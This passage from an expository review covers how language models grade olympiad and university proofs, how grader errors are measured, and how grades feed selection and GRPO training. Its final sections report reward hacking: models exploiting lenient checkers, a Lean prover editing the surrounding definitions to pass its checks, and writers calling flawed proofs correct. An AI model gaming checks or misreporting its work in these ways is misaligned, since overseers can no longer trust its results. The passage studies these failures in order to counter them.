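|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |

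The method helped the three models that had marked too generously but made little difference to DeepSeek, which had marked too low. The average mark Kimi gave became almost right, but its kappa remained low, so it was still giving many individual proofs the wrong mark.

For example, one solution to Problem 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad defined a graph incorrectly and deserved 0 points. When Gemini graded it repeatedly in the ordinary way, it penalised the definition but gave credit for later steps that depended on it, and its most common mark was 6. When Gemini had to argue for a mark of 0, it explained that applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing, and MABGrader chose 0.

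A solution to Problem 5 is less convincing evidence. All 16 ordinary grading attempts gave it 7 points, but the human mark was 5. Gemini rated the arguments for 5 and 7 as equally fair, and MABGrader chose 5 only because it broke the tie in favour of the lower mark. (In the paper's description of the algorithm, it breaks ties at random.) Some of the improvement may therefore come from a built-in preference for lower marks, which would be a disadvantage with a grader that is already too harsh.

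The bandit algorithm itself accounts for little of the gain in accuracy and mainly saves computation. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every mark five times and choosing the best gave a kappa of 0.56, almost the same as MABGrader's 0.57, but took 40 ratings instead of 16. MABGrader still needs 24 calls per proof, including the eight that produce the arguments, compared with 16 for the ordinary vote.

Ospanov and colleagues chose c = 0.25 after comparing five values on the same 48 proofs, which may make the results look slightly too good. The method also needs both a reference solution and a marking scheme.

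## Testing a grader against human marks

Every error rate given so far depends on human marks, which can also be wrong. If an expert overlooks a gap and the grader finds it, its correct verdict counts as a false rejection. Anyone validating a grader therefore has to find out how reliable the human markers are before scoring the grader against them.

### Collecting and marking the proofs

A sound test has five stages.

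1. Collect proofs by several models, preferably on recent problems, with both valid and flawed proofs from each model.
2. Agree on rules for gaps, small slips and outside theorems, and try them on a small batch.
3. Have two experts independently mark a good share of the proofs, and record how often they agree before they talk to each other.
4. Settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third expert.
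5. Run the grader with its prompt and settings already fixed, and only then compute its error rates.

A grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the proof, so a test should include proofs from several models. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, but 85% to 88% of the proofs by three other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 91.6% of o3's proofs correctly, so they were not simply harder to judge. A test with only o3's proofs would underrate o3 as a grader and overrate Gemini.

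Thirteen judges marked the 5,062 proofs in the Open Proof Corpus over four weeks. All had competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of their country's selection for it. Four of them first marked about 300 proofs as a pilot. Two judges marked each of roughly 35% of these, and the team clarified its rules after the pilot. Judges could decline a proof they did not feel competent to mark. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of proofs. The five experts who marked ProofBench for Ma and colleagues also went through a calibration phase before they started.

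### How well experts agree

| Test set | What the experts gave | Proofs with two or more markers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofBench | Marks from 0 to 7 | 41% of 435 | 87.5% within one point |
| Open Proof Corpus | Correct or incorrect | About 10% of 5,062 | 90.4% gave the same verdict |
| Trojan-Bench | Marks from 0 to 7 | All 48 | Kappa of 0.76, 85% within one point |

Trojan-Bench is Ospanov and colleagues' set of proofs with planted errors. Its two experts gave exactly the same mark to only 58% of the proofs. The 85% figure comes from 48 proofs, so it has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points and is compatible with the ProofBench figure.

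Agreement within one point overstates a grader's skill, because some of it would occur even if the grader ignored the proof. In the RefGrader experiments, a grader that always gave the most common mark would have come within one point of the human mark 56% of the time. The best o3 grader on ProofBench, which took the median of five marks, did so 77.7% of the time, about 10 percentage points less often than the experts did with each other. The real gap may be larger, because where several experts had marked a proof, o3 was compared with the mark they settled on, which is more stable than one expert's first mark.

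It is tempting to read the 90.4% from the Open Proof Corpus as the accuracy of a human judge, but it is the rate at which two judges agreed. If each judge is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2.$$

This gives $p \approx 5\%$, so a single judge would be right about 95% of the time.

The true error rate is probably higher, because it is doubtful that the judges make mistakes independently. Two people can easily miss the same subtle error and so agree on the wrong verdict. After the first few hundred proofs, the judges also saw a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. The team checked that this did not make the judges' verdicts agree more often with o4-mini's, but two judges who read the same list may still overlook the same things.

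### Why the best graders cannot be ranked

Wrong labels limit the score that even a perfect grader can get. If the grader is wrong with probability $e$ and the label with probability $p$, again independently, the measured accuracy is

$$(1-e)(1-p) + ep.$$

If a human judge is wrong on $p = 5\%$ of proofs, a perfect grader agrees with the human marks 95% of the time, a grader as accurate as one human judge agrees 90.5% of the time, and a grader that is wrong 10% of the time agrees 86% of the time.

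On the 292 test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 scored 89.3% with one judgement and 90.8% with the majority of five. Grok 4 scored 89.8% with a majority. The two majority scores differ by about 3 proofs, but around 15 of the labels are probably wrong, so the ranking may depend on which wrong labels each model happens to match. A grader can even drop in the ranking as it improves, because finding an error the annotators missed lowers its score. A grader that missed the same errors as the annotators, but was otherwise correct, would outscore a perfect one.

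Mahdavi and colleagues concluded that this test set is unsuitable for strong graders because GPT-OSS-120B already reached 87.7% with eight judgements per proof. They treated 90.4% as the annotators' accuracy, which sets the ceiling for graders too low, but their conclusion holds for models that score near the top. The labels are accurate enough to show that GPT-4.1, at 61.4%, is a much worse grader than GPT-5.

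Adding more proofs with equally noisy labels would reduce the sampling error but leave the ceiling at 95%. Using more markers per proof would raise the ceiling. If three markers each make errors independently 5% of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7% of the time, but it would still miss errors in a proof that nearly everyone overlooks.

### Rejections that turned out to be right

In the review mentioned earlier, Huang and colleagues examined solutions from IMO-GradingBench that human markers had given full marks but their progressive method had rejected. They called the grader's objection critical if it pointed to a serious error or a skipped step that is hard to fill, minor if it concerned a typo or an easily repaired slip, and nonsense if the grader had misunderstood the mathematics.

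| Grader | Rejections reviewed | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

One of their examples asks for all functions $f$ from the integers to the integers such that

$$f(x - f(xy)) = f(x)f(1-y)$$

for all $x$ and $y$. The solution considers functions that are zero at some positive integer and shows that the smallest such integer is 2 or 3. If it is 2, the solution looks for a function that is zero at exactly the even integers, and finds one. It does not first show that the zeros must be exactly the even integers, so it has not ruled out other functions. Like Proof C, which checks five of six remainders, it covers only some of the possibilities and then concludes as if it had covered them all.

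Another example is less clear. GPT-5 objected to a sign error in a geometry solution, and the reviewers agreed, although they note that the error cancels out and leaves the construction correct. They suggest a mark of 5 or 6. (The coefficients in GPT-5's objection do not occur in the solution printed with it, so the objection may belong to a different solution.)

The review makes it possible to correct a measured false rejection rate. If $q$ is the measured rate and $c$ the share of those rejections that were right, the corrected rate is

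$$\frac{q(1-c)}{1-qc}.$$

The denominator is smaller than 1 because the flawed proofs no longer count as valid.

GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of the supposedly valid proofs with the progressive method. If half of those rejections were right, as in the sample, its false rejection rate was about 8%. The sample had only 20 cases, so the share of correct rejections could plausibly lie between 30% and 70%, which would put the false rejection rate between 5% and 11%. Under the strict convention that a minor error also makes a proof flawed, the rate would be about 3%.

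For a grader like Qwen3-30B, the correction would lower a measured rate of 15% only to 14%, because 19 of 20 rejections were of proofs without a critical error. Proof errors missing from the labels therefore make strong graders look much harsher than they are, and a strong grader can appear no better than a weak one.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. About 300 of the 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench have full marks, and GPT-5-mini rejected about 45 of them. If half of these rejections were right, at least 7% of the solutions with full marks contain a critical error. The share may be higher, because the review did not include solutions that both the markers and the grader accepted. Errors in those would lower the grader's error recall, so a fair correction would also require experts to check a sample of them.

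The reviewers were also testing their own method and could see the grader's objection. Seeing the objection makes a real error easier to find but may make a small one seem more serious. A stricter review would mix these proofs with others and have new experts mark them without seeing any objection.

### Scoring well without reading the mathematics

Even when every label is correct, a grader can score higher on a test by relying on features other than the validity of the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the Open Proof Corpus test proofs, using two methods that do not follow the argument.

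The first was a small two-layer neural network. Its input was an embedding of the problem and proof, which is a list of numbers that summarises a text. This classifier was right on 75.3% of the proofs, while Claude Sonnet 4, grading by reading them, was right on 70.6%.

The second was a fixed rule that accepts a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a row of three hyphens. The rule scored 65.1%, more than Qwen3-8B (64.4%) or GPT-4.1 (61.4%). It works because language models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more valid proofs than the others, tend to separate sections with three hyphens.

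The rule's score is less remarkable than it sounds because only 36% of the test proofs are valid, according to *The Open Proof Corpus*, so a grader that rejected everything would score 64%. Mahdavi and colleagues list a baseline of 53.2%, which cannot be the score for rejecting everything if the 36% is right. The classifier is better evidence of a problem because it scores 11 points higher than a grader that rejects everything. Balanced accuracy would give such a grader only 50%, but it would not remove the cues that the classifier uses.

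Balancing the test set removes many of these shortcuts. Suppose that model X wrote 80 valid and 20 flawed proofs, and model Y wrote 20 valid and 80 flawed ones. A grader that accepts everything in X's style and rejects everything in Y's is right 80% of the time. If the test includes only 20 valid and 20 flawed proofs from each model, the same grader is right half the time. Using equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs for each problem also stops the rule about triangles from working.

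This is why Mahdavi and colleagues included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions for each of their 19 problems with whole-number answers. They chose competition problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved at least once but less than 70% of the time, and had that model and a large Qwen3 model write the solutions. A precision well above 50% on this set suggests that a grader is judging the content and not just the topic or the author's style.

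Balancing the number of solutions per model may still leave some cues, since a model might write longer or more hesitant solutions when it is wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues recommend such a set as an addition to human-marked proofs. They consider the labels of their 204 competition proofs the most reliable they have, but that set is unbalanced because Gemini wrote most of the valid proofs.

### Planting errors in correct proofs

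A test designer who adds the errors to a proof knows in advance where each one is and what type it is. Proofs C and D of the small theorem were made this way from the valid Proofs B and A.

To build Trojan-Bench, Ospanov and colleagues matched the parts of each reference solution to the items in its marking scheme, picked a target mark at random, and planted errors that should bring the solution down to that mark. Errors in a fundamental step, such as the definition on which the rest of the proof depends, carried larger deductions. Two experts then marked all 48 altered solutions.

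The planted errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors such as a wrong construction, 8 calculation mistakes and 6 incomplete justifications. These labels let a tester see which kinds of error a grader misses, and whether its explanation identifies the planted error or one that isn't there. Comparing each edited proof with the original would also show whether the error changes the grader's mark. But the numbers are small, so if a grader found half of the 27 logical gaps, the margin of error would be about 19 percentage points.

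Planted errors can't show how often a grader misses the errors that models make on their own. GPT-5 accepted the flawed proof with the star and the polygon, where the error was in the central idea. Nobody would arrive at that proof by editing a correct solution. The designers also chose the mix of errors, so a grader's average score on the set partly reflects their choice. Trojan-Bench provides little evidence about false rejections, because apparently only about six of its proofs contain no planted error.

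To produce more test proofs cheaply, Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant the errors. The model received a target score for each item in the marking scheme and wrote a flawed proof. It then criticised and revised the proof until it had approved it twice in a row or completed five rounds. This produced 200 proofs from four competitions.

Experts marked 50 of these. Their marks had a kappa of 0.78 with the intended marks, and 83% were within one point, so about one intended mark in six was off by two points or more. On the olympiad problems in both sets, the graders' kappa was about 0.07 higher for the machine-made proofs than for the human-made ones, which suggests that the machine-made errors are easier to find.

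### Seven graders on university mathematics

Most of these test sets consist largely of competition problems. Gonzalez and colleagues instead tested seven graders on proofs at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Their 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking and worked only on problems in fields they publish in. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

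The table shows three of the seven graders. The false rejection rates of GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick can be calculated from the other two columns and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Error recall | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 62.0% | 8.7% (calculated) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 60.4% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 25.2% | 2.5% (calculated) |

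DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, but only because its two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. In 1,000 such proofs, it would wrongly accept about 128 of the 323 flawed ones and wrongly reject about 83 of the 677 valid ones. GPT-5.2 Pro would make fewer mistakes of both kinds, with about 123 wrong acceptances and 59 wrong rejections, although its pass rate is further from the experts'. A matching pass rate or average mark is therefore poor evidence that a grader judges individual proofs well.

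The bias also varied by subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick marked combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max marked them 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that graders reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous.

The larger positive bias in combinatorics may arise partly because many more of its proofs deserved less than full marks, and only those proofs can be overmarked. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed 27.3% of the combinatorics problems and all the differential equations problems. A grader with the same error recall in every subject would therefore still show a larger positive bias in combinatorics. Separate error recall and false rejection rates for each subject would show whether combinatorics proofs are harder for the graders to judge.

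Gonzalez and colleagues tested several other explanations for the leniency. Graders barely favoured proofs by models from their own family, with effects between −0.014 and +0.033. The graders were about as lenient when asked for a pass or fail instead of a mark. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations of 0.17 and 0.16 account for less than 3% of the variation in their marks.

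The pass mark of 0.9 may explain more. The next mark down, 0.75, was for a nearly accurate proof with one small, isolated mistake. A grader that gave such a proof 0.9 is counted as accepting a flawed proof, just like a grader that passed a completely wrong one. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the proofs that the experts failed, and in some of these cases it may have differed from the experts by only one step on the scale. Reporting error recall separately for proofs with a human mark of 0.5 or less would show how many serious errors the graders missed.

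## Using the grades to select proofs and to train models

Besides comparing models, developers can use grades to choose which of several proofs a system keeps, or to reward a model while it learns to write proofs. Both uses compare attempts at the same problem, so a grader that marks every attempt a point too high can still be useful if it ranks the attempts correctly.

### Keeping the best of several proofs

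In best-of-n selection, a model writes n proofs of one problem, a grader marks each one, and the system keeps the proof with the highest mark. Ma and colleagues tested this with o3 as both writer and grader. The model wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems from 2025, and three experts marked the 464 proofs. The table shows the experts' average mark for the chosen proofs.

| How the system chooses among 16 proofs | Average human mark out of 7 |
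|---|---|
| o3 accepts or rejects each proof | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader marks each proof | 4.14 |
| Highest human mark | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the accept-or-reject grader and the best possible choice. Even an independent expert would probably not reach the best possible choice's score of 4.62, because that score comes from using the same human marks both to select the proof and to score it.

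An accept-or-reject grader does badly here partly because of ties. Suppose that one of the 16 proofs deserves 7 points, three deserve 5 and the rest deserve 1. If the grader accepts the best four, the system has to pick one of them at random and gets 5.5 points on average. If the grader rejects all 16, a random pick averages 2.1 points. Mahdavi and colleagues, who used the same proofs, report that 15 of the 29 problems had no proof worth 6 points or more. On those problems, even a perfect accept-or-reject grader would reject every attempt, and the system would have to pick at random.

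Besides using a different scale from the other grader, ProofGrader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and it took the median of five marks. When o3 gave marks out of 7 without any materials, it chose significantly worse proofs than it did with a marking scheme, so the materials account for part of ProofGrader's advantage.

### Marks and repeated verdicts

Mahdavi and colleagues found no consistent advantage of marks out of 7 over verdicts. They had GPT-OSS-120B and a large Qwen3 model choose among the same 464 proofs, and among eight proofs by o4-mini for each of 60 problems from the Open Proof Corpus. The models judged every proof 32 times, and the proof with the best average was chosen. Averaging removes most ties, because a proof with 29 acceptances out of 32 ranks above one with 25.

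Marks did lead to better choices when the measure was the average human mark, which suggests that they help find the best of several incorrect proofs. This matters a lot on the 29 problems, because the 15 without a correct proof contribute between 27% and 37% of all the points even with the best possible choices. Someone who wants only complete proofs has less reason to prefer marks.

Neither study settles the question. On 29 problems, choosing a different proof for one of them can change the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. The studies' results with grading materials also differ. A reference solution or marking scheme did not improve selection for Mahdavi and colleagues, but it made the Qwen3 model's choices worse.

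A grader can also compare proofs in pairs. With 16 proofs, comparing every pair takes 120 calls, and a knockout tournament takes 15. ProofGrader, which needs 80 calls, beat both methods in Ma and colleagues' test. Mahdavi and colleagues found no clear winner between pairwise comparison and separate judgements, and they suggest combining the two when there are many candidates. A knockout first reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the grader then judges each finalist 32 times. This takes about 750 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging all 256 proofs 32 times. In a preliminary test on Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time.

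A grader can select a good proof only if the model has written one. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* compares ways of using about the same number of tokens on first attempts at 30 problems. A jury of other models gave the selected proofs 139 of 210 points when one version of Nemotron made 256 attempts per problem, and 159 when that version made 128 and another made 64. The second version solved problems that the first could not, so variety among the attempts helped more than their number.

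### How training compares attempts

Training can use the same comparisons to change the model that writes the proofs. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, and a grader gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

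Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The standard version also divides the advantage by the spread of the rewards in the group, but some projects omit this step.

The table shows what two imperfect graders would do with the same four proofs.

| | Proof 1 | Proof 2 | Proof 3 | Proof 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human mark | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
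| Advantage | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mark from a generous grader | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Advantage | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mark from a grader with a wrong order | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Advantage | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Both graders have a mean absolute error of 1 point. The generous grader has a bias of +1 but gives the right advantages, because adding a constant to every mark also adds it to the average, which is then subtracted. The other grader has no bias, but training on its marks makes proof 3 more likely and proof 2 less likely.

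The constant cancels only while the marks stay within the scale. If four proofs deserve 7, 7, 6 and 5 points, a grader that is two points too generous gives all of them 7, and every advantage becomes zero. The advantages are also zero when an accept-or-reject grader with a pass mark of 7 grades the four proofs in the table, since it rejects them all. Marks out of 7 still provide a signal in groups where every proof would be rejected, though they also reward whatever earns partial credit.

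### False lessons and missing signals

The harm from a grader's errors depends on how often the model succeeds. Suppose 10% of the model's attempts at each problem are valid and it writes them in groups of 16. The first two rows of the next table give rates from Mahdavi and colleagues' comparison of overall verdicts and step checks, described earlier. The other rows hold if these rates apply to every attempt independently and each accepted proof earns a reward of 1.

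| | Overall verdict | Step check |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs accepted | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Valid proofs rewarded per group | 1.26 | 0.58 |
| Flawed proofs rewarded per group | 1.14 | 0.17 |
| Share of rewarded proofs that are valid | 52% | 77% |
| Groups with no valid proof rewarded | 27% | 55% |
| Groups with no proof rewarded at all | 7% | 46% |

With the overall verdict, almost half of the rewards go to flawed proofs. The step check rewards far fewer flawed proofs, but in more than half of the groups it rewards no valid proof. This is partly unavoidable, because 18.5% of the groups contain no valid proof.

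Groups in which the grader rewards only flawed proofs are the most harmful. They make up 20% of all groups with the overall verdict and 9% with the step check. Among groups that contain any reward, the shares are 21% and 17%, a much smaller difference than the gap between 52% and 77% suggests. The overall verdict often rewards both a valid proof and a flawed one in the same group, so at least part of the signal is right.

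Generating more proofs can make up for valid ones that go unrewarded. If the model wrote 2.2 times as many proofs, the step check would reward as many valid proofs as the overall verdict does now, and only a third as many flawed ones. A strict grader is therefore attractive when generating proofs takes little compute. But more attempts would not help with valid proofs that the grader rejects every time, such as those in an unfamiliar style, and training would gradually make that style rarer.

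Training projects also try to avoid problems that produce no signal. For Nemotron, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov et al.) kept 9,597 problems that the model solved in one to three of four attempts, and its training method filters out groups whose rewards are all equal. These filters also depend on a grader. At the overall verdict's false-acceptance rate, a problem that the model cannot solve would have a 28% chance of at least one accepted proof in four attempts. It could therefore enter the training set even though every reward it produces is false.

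### Choosing a grader for QED-Nano

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs. Since the training used GRPO, they chose the grader with a measure that is unaffected by constant shifts in the marks. For each problem, they calculated the advantages from the grader's marks and from the reference marks, then averaged the absolute differences. In the example with four proofs, the generous grader scores 0, the best possible score, and the grader with the wrong order scores 1.

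Their first test used 438 human-marked solutions to 22 problems from MathArena. The grader was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model quick enough to mark thousands of proofs during training.

| Prompt | Error in the advantages |
|---|---|
| ProofBench, strict | 1.21 |
| GIMO | 1.36 |
| ProofBench, flexible | 1.43 |
| Simple | 1.56 |
| OPC | 1.57 |

The strict prompt's lead is better evidence than the earlier comparison by Ma and colleagues that small graders need firm instructions, because lowering every mark by the same amount cannot improve this measure. However, the measure depends on more than the order of the proofs. A grader that gave all four proofs in the example the same mark would score 1.5 while providing no information about which is better, so the figures would be easier to interpret alongside that grader's score.

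The strict prompt may also penalize unusual proofs. It contains the mapping rule described earlier, but the printed version includes the instruction to "auto-penalize for omitting a rubric step". This contradicts the rule before it, so it may be a misprint of the opposite instruction. Like the comparison by Ma and colleagues, the test does not separate proofs by the route they take.

A second test compared the graders' marks with Gemini 3 Pro's on solutions to 60 of the training problems. Adding a reference solution to the strict prompt slightly increased the error for all three graders. The error rose from 1.19 to 1.26 for GPT-OSS-20B at the medium reasoning setting, which Qu and colleagues chose for training, and from 1.16 to 1.24 for GPT-OSS-120B at the same setting. These differences are small, and the errors are measured against Gemini's marks instead of human experts' marks, but the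 results gave no reason to use longer prompts.

### What the training achieved

Training had two main stages. The base model first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, a much larger model. In a side experiment, training on 4,300 correct proofs, each of a different problem, worked better than training on the full set of 7,500, which included incorrect proofs. In the second stage, the model trained with GRPO. It wrote 16 attempts per problem, and the grader marked each attempt against a marking scheme. Later in this stage, the model also learned to continue from a summary of its own earlier work.

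The next table shows the results. IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 proof problems from Luong and colleagues, and IMO-AnswerBench is their set of problems with final answers. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
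| With repeated attempts and selection | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Almost all of the improvement on IMO-ProofBench before the last row came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added only half a point there, well within the uncertainty, but 11.6 points on ProofBench. The marking schemes used in training followed the ProofBench format, so some of that gain may come from learning to write proofs that suit such schemes. This does not as easily explain the 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench, because a final answer is right or wrong regardless of how the proof is written.

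The procedure in the last row uses about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt. The model writes several solutions, repeatedly combines them into new ones, and chooses one in a knockout tournament. With this procedure, the small model came close to DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters.

### Rewarding a grader for real errors

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained both the writer and its grader, which they call a verifier. They collected 17,503 proof problems from competitions and had experts mark a sample of model-written proofs. A complete proof gets 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw gets 0. If the expert's mark is $s$ and the grader's is $s'$, the grader's reward is

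$$1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that its output has the right format.

A grader can earn this reward even if it invents errors, as with the reward Mahdavi and colleagues used. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on expert ratings of the grader's reports. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported errors are real and whether they justify the mark. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct mark can earn nothing if the report contains an invented error.

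With the extra reward, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks remained equally accurate. The meta-verifier measured this quality, so part of the gain may come from reports that suit it. Kong and colleagues use a similar idea with more direct human supervision. They reward a grader for analysis that agrees with the expert annotations, then accept a proof only if all eight of the grader's checks accept it. On held-out proofs, this combination clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting.

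### Keeping the lowest confirmed mark

As the proof-writing model improved, its errors became harder to find and experts took longer to mark its proofs. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic rule.

1. The grader analyses the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of these checks support it.
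3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest mark are confirmed, the proof receives that mark.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof receives 1. In all other cases, Shao and colleagues discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose eight analyses of Proof D, which contains a false sentence about two different factors, give six marks of 1 and two of 0.5. If the meta-verifier confirms both lower marks and k is 2, the proof receives 0.5 even though the median is 1, because the method aggregates the marks pessimistically after checking the objections.

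That check can keep many valid proofs from being rejected. In the earlier example with eight independent checks, the any-rejection rule rejected 21.6% of valid proofs. If the meta-verifier dismissed four fifths of the false objections and one confirmed objection were enough to reject a proof, the rate would fall to 4.7%. Even if it also dismissed a tenth of the real objections, the eight checks would catch 99% of flawed proofs.

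In the last two rounds of training, the rule replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its marks agreed well with expert judgement. But if every analysis misses an error, the rule marks the proof as complete, and the next version of the grader trains on that label and learns to accept the error.

### Rewarding the writer for admitting mistakes

The writer's reward is based on the grader's mark for its proof. However, Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore added a reward for an accurate self-assessment:

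$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q.$$

Here $s$ is the grader's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own mark, and $q$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. The formula applies if the response has the right format. The table gives the reward when $q$ is 1.

| Grader's mark | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
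| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer earns 0.24 points more for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, but a correct proof earns much more than an honest report of a failed one. If the grader wrongly accepts a flawed proof, a writer that recognises the flaw and gives itself 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof correct earns 1. The self-assessment term therefore rewards agreement with the grader, which encourages honesty only when the grader is right.

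With extensive search, the final model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert markers. Shao and colleagues also report that single attempts by the model beat those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but the model's own grader marked those attempts. The expert results are much stronger evidence, because the model had been trained to earn high marks from earlier versions of that grader.

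The main experiments isolate the meta-verifier's effect on the grader's reports, but they do not include a writer trained without the self-assessment reward. Moshkov and colleagues left that reward out when they trained Nemotron. In complete runs on 30 problems, with the same model writing, checking and revising, the jury gave the trained version 180 of 210 points and the version it started from 162. Training can therefore improve the model without the self-assessment reward, though the reward might have increased the improvement.

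Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 as an accept-or-reject grader to train another model, SU-01. To help the model learn more from hard problems, they stored rare successful proofs for later training steps. When a group of proofs had an average reward below 0.5, they also turned the failed ones into new tasks that asked the model to find and repair the errors.

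### Learning what the grader misses

False acceptances do the most damage when a model can produce them on purpose. Suppose that a grader accepts valid proofs with probability $a$ and all flawed proofs with the same probability $f$. If a share $v$ of the model's proofs is valid, its average reward is

$$f + (a-f)\,v.$$

As long as $a$ is greater than $f$, a model can increase its expected reward only by writing more valid proofs. Random errors of this kind therefore slow training without changing its direction.

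Real graders accept some kinds of flawed proof much more readily than others. In the worked example, a model with 10% valid proofs receives an average reward of 0.15 under the overall verdict. If the grader accepted half of all flawed proofs written in a certain polished style, a model that wrote only flawed proofs in that style would receive an average of 0.5, so training would favour the style. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing the intended task better.

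*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that such patterns matter, using a checker that accepts the right answer and certain wrong ones. The experiments keep the rate of false acceptances fixed but vary how many problems share the same wrong answer. Two corrections that removed the same number of the checker's errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. A grader's error recall alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from it.

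Training a model against a lenient checker can severely reduce its accuracy even as its reward rises. In a toy experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of responses that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Step scores and marking schemes can fail in the same way. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a model trained with the product of its step scores as the reward. The reward rose rapidly, but the share of correct final answers hardly changed. VeriGate uses step scores only when checking the final answers gives no signal, which makes the step scores harder to exploit.

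*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern on health and research questions, where a language model checked each answer against a list of criteria. The training score kept rising, but the score from a stronger judge peaked and then fell, by 22 points on one test set. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step, so that no fixed template satisfies them all. A marking scheme for proofs would need more care, because leaving out the checkpoint for a particular case could reward proofs that omit that case.

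A better grader reduces the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers medicine and science, a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its grader peaked early, as judged by a stronger panel, while one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader kept improving. Even with the better grader, the panel rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the training grader had newly credited.

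Proof assistants can have loopholes too. During the training of *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which writes proofs in Lean, the pass rate surged around step 80. The checks confirmed that the code was valid and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could cheat by editing the surrounding definitions and commands. The developers added a program that inspects the structure of the code for this cheating, which largely disappeared after they resumed training from step 80.

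### Signs of gaming in written proofs

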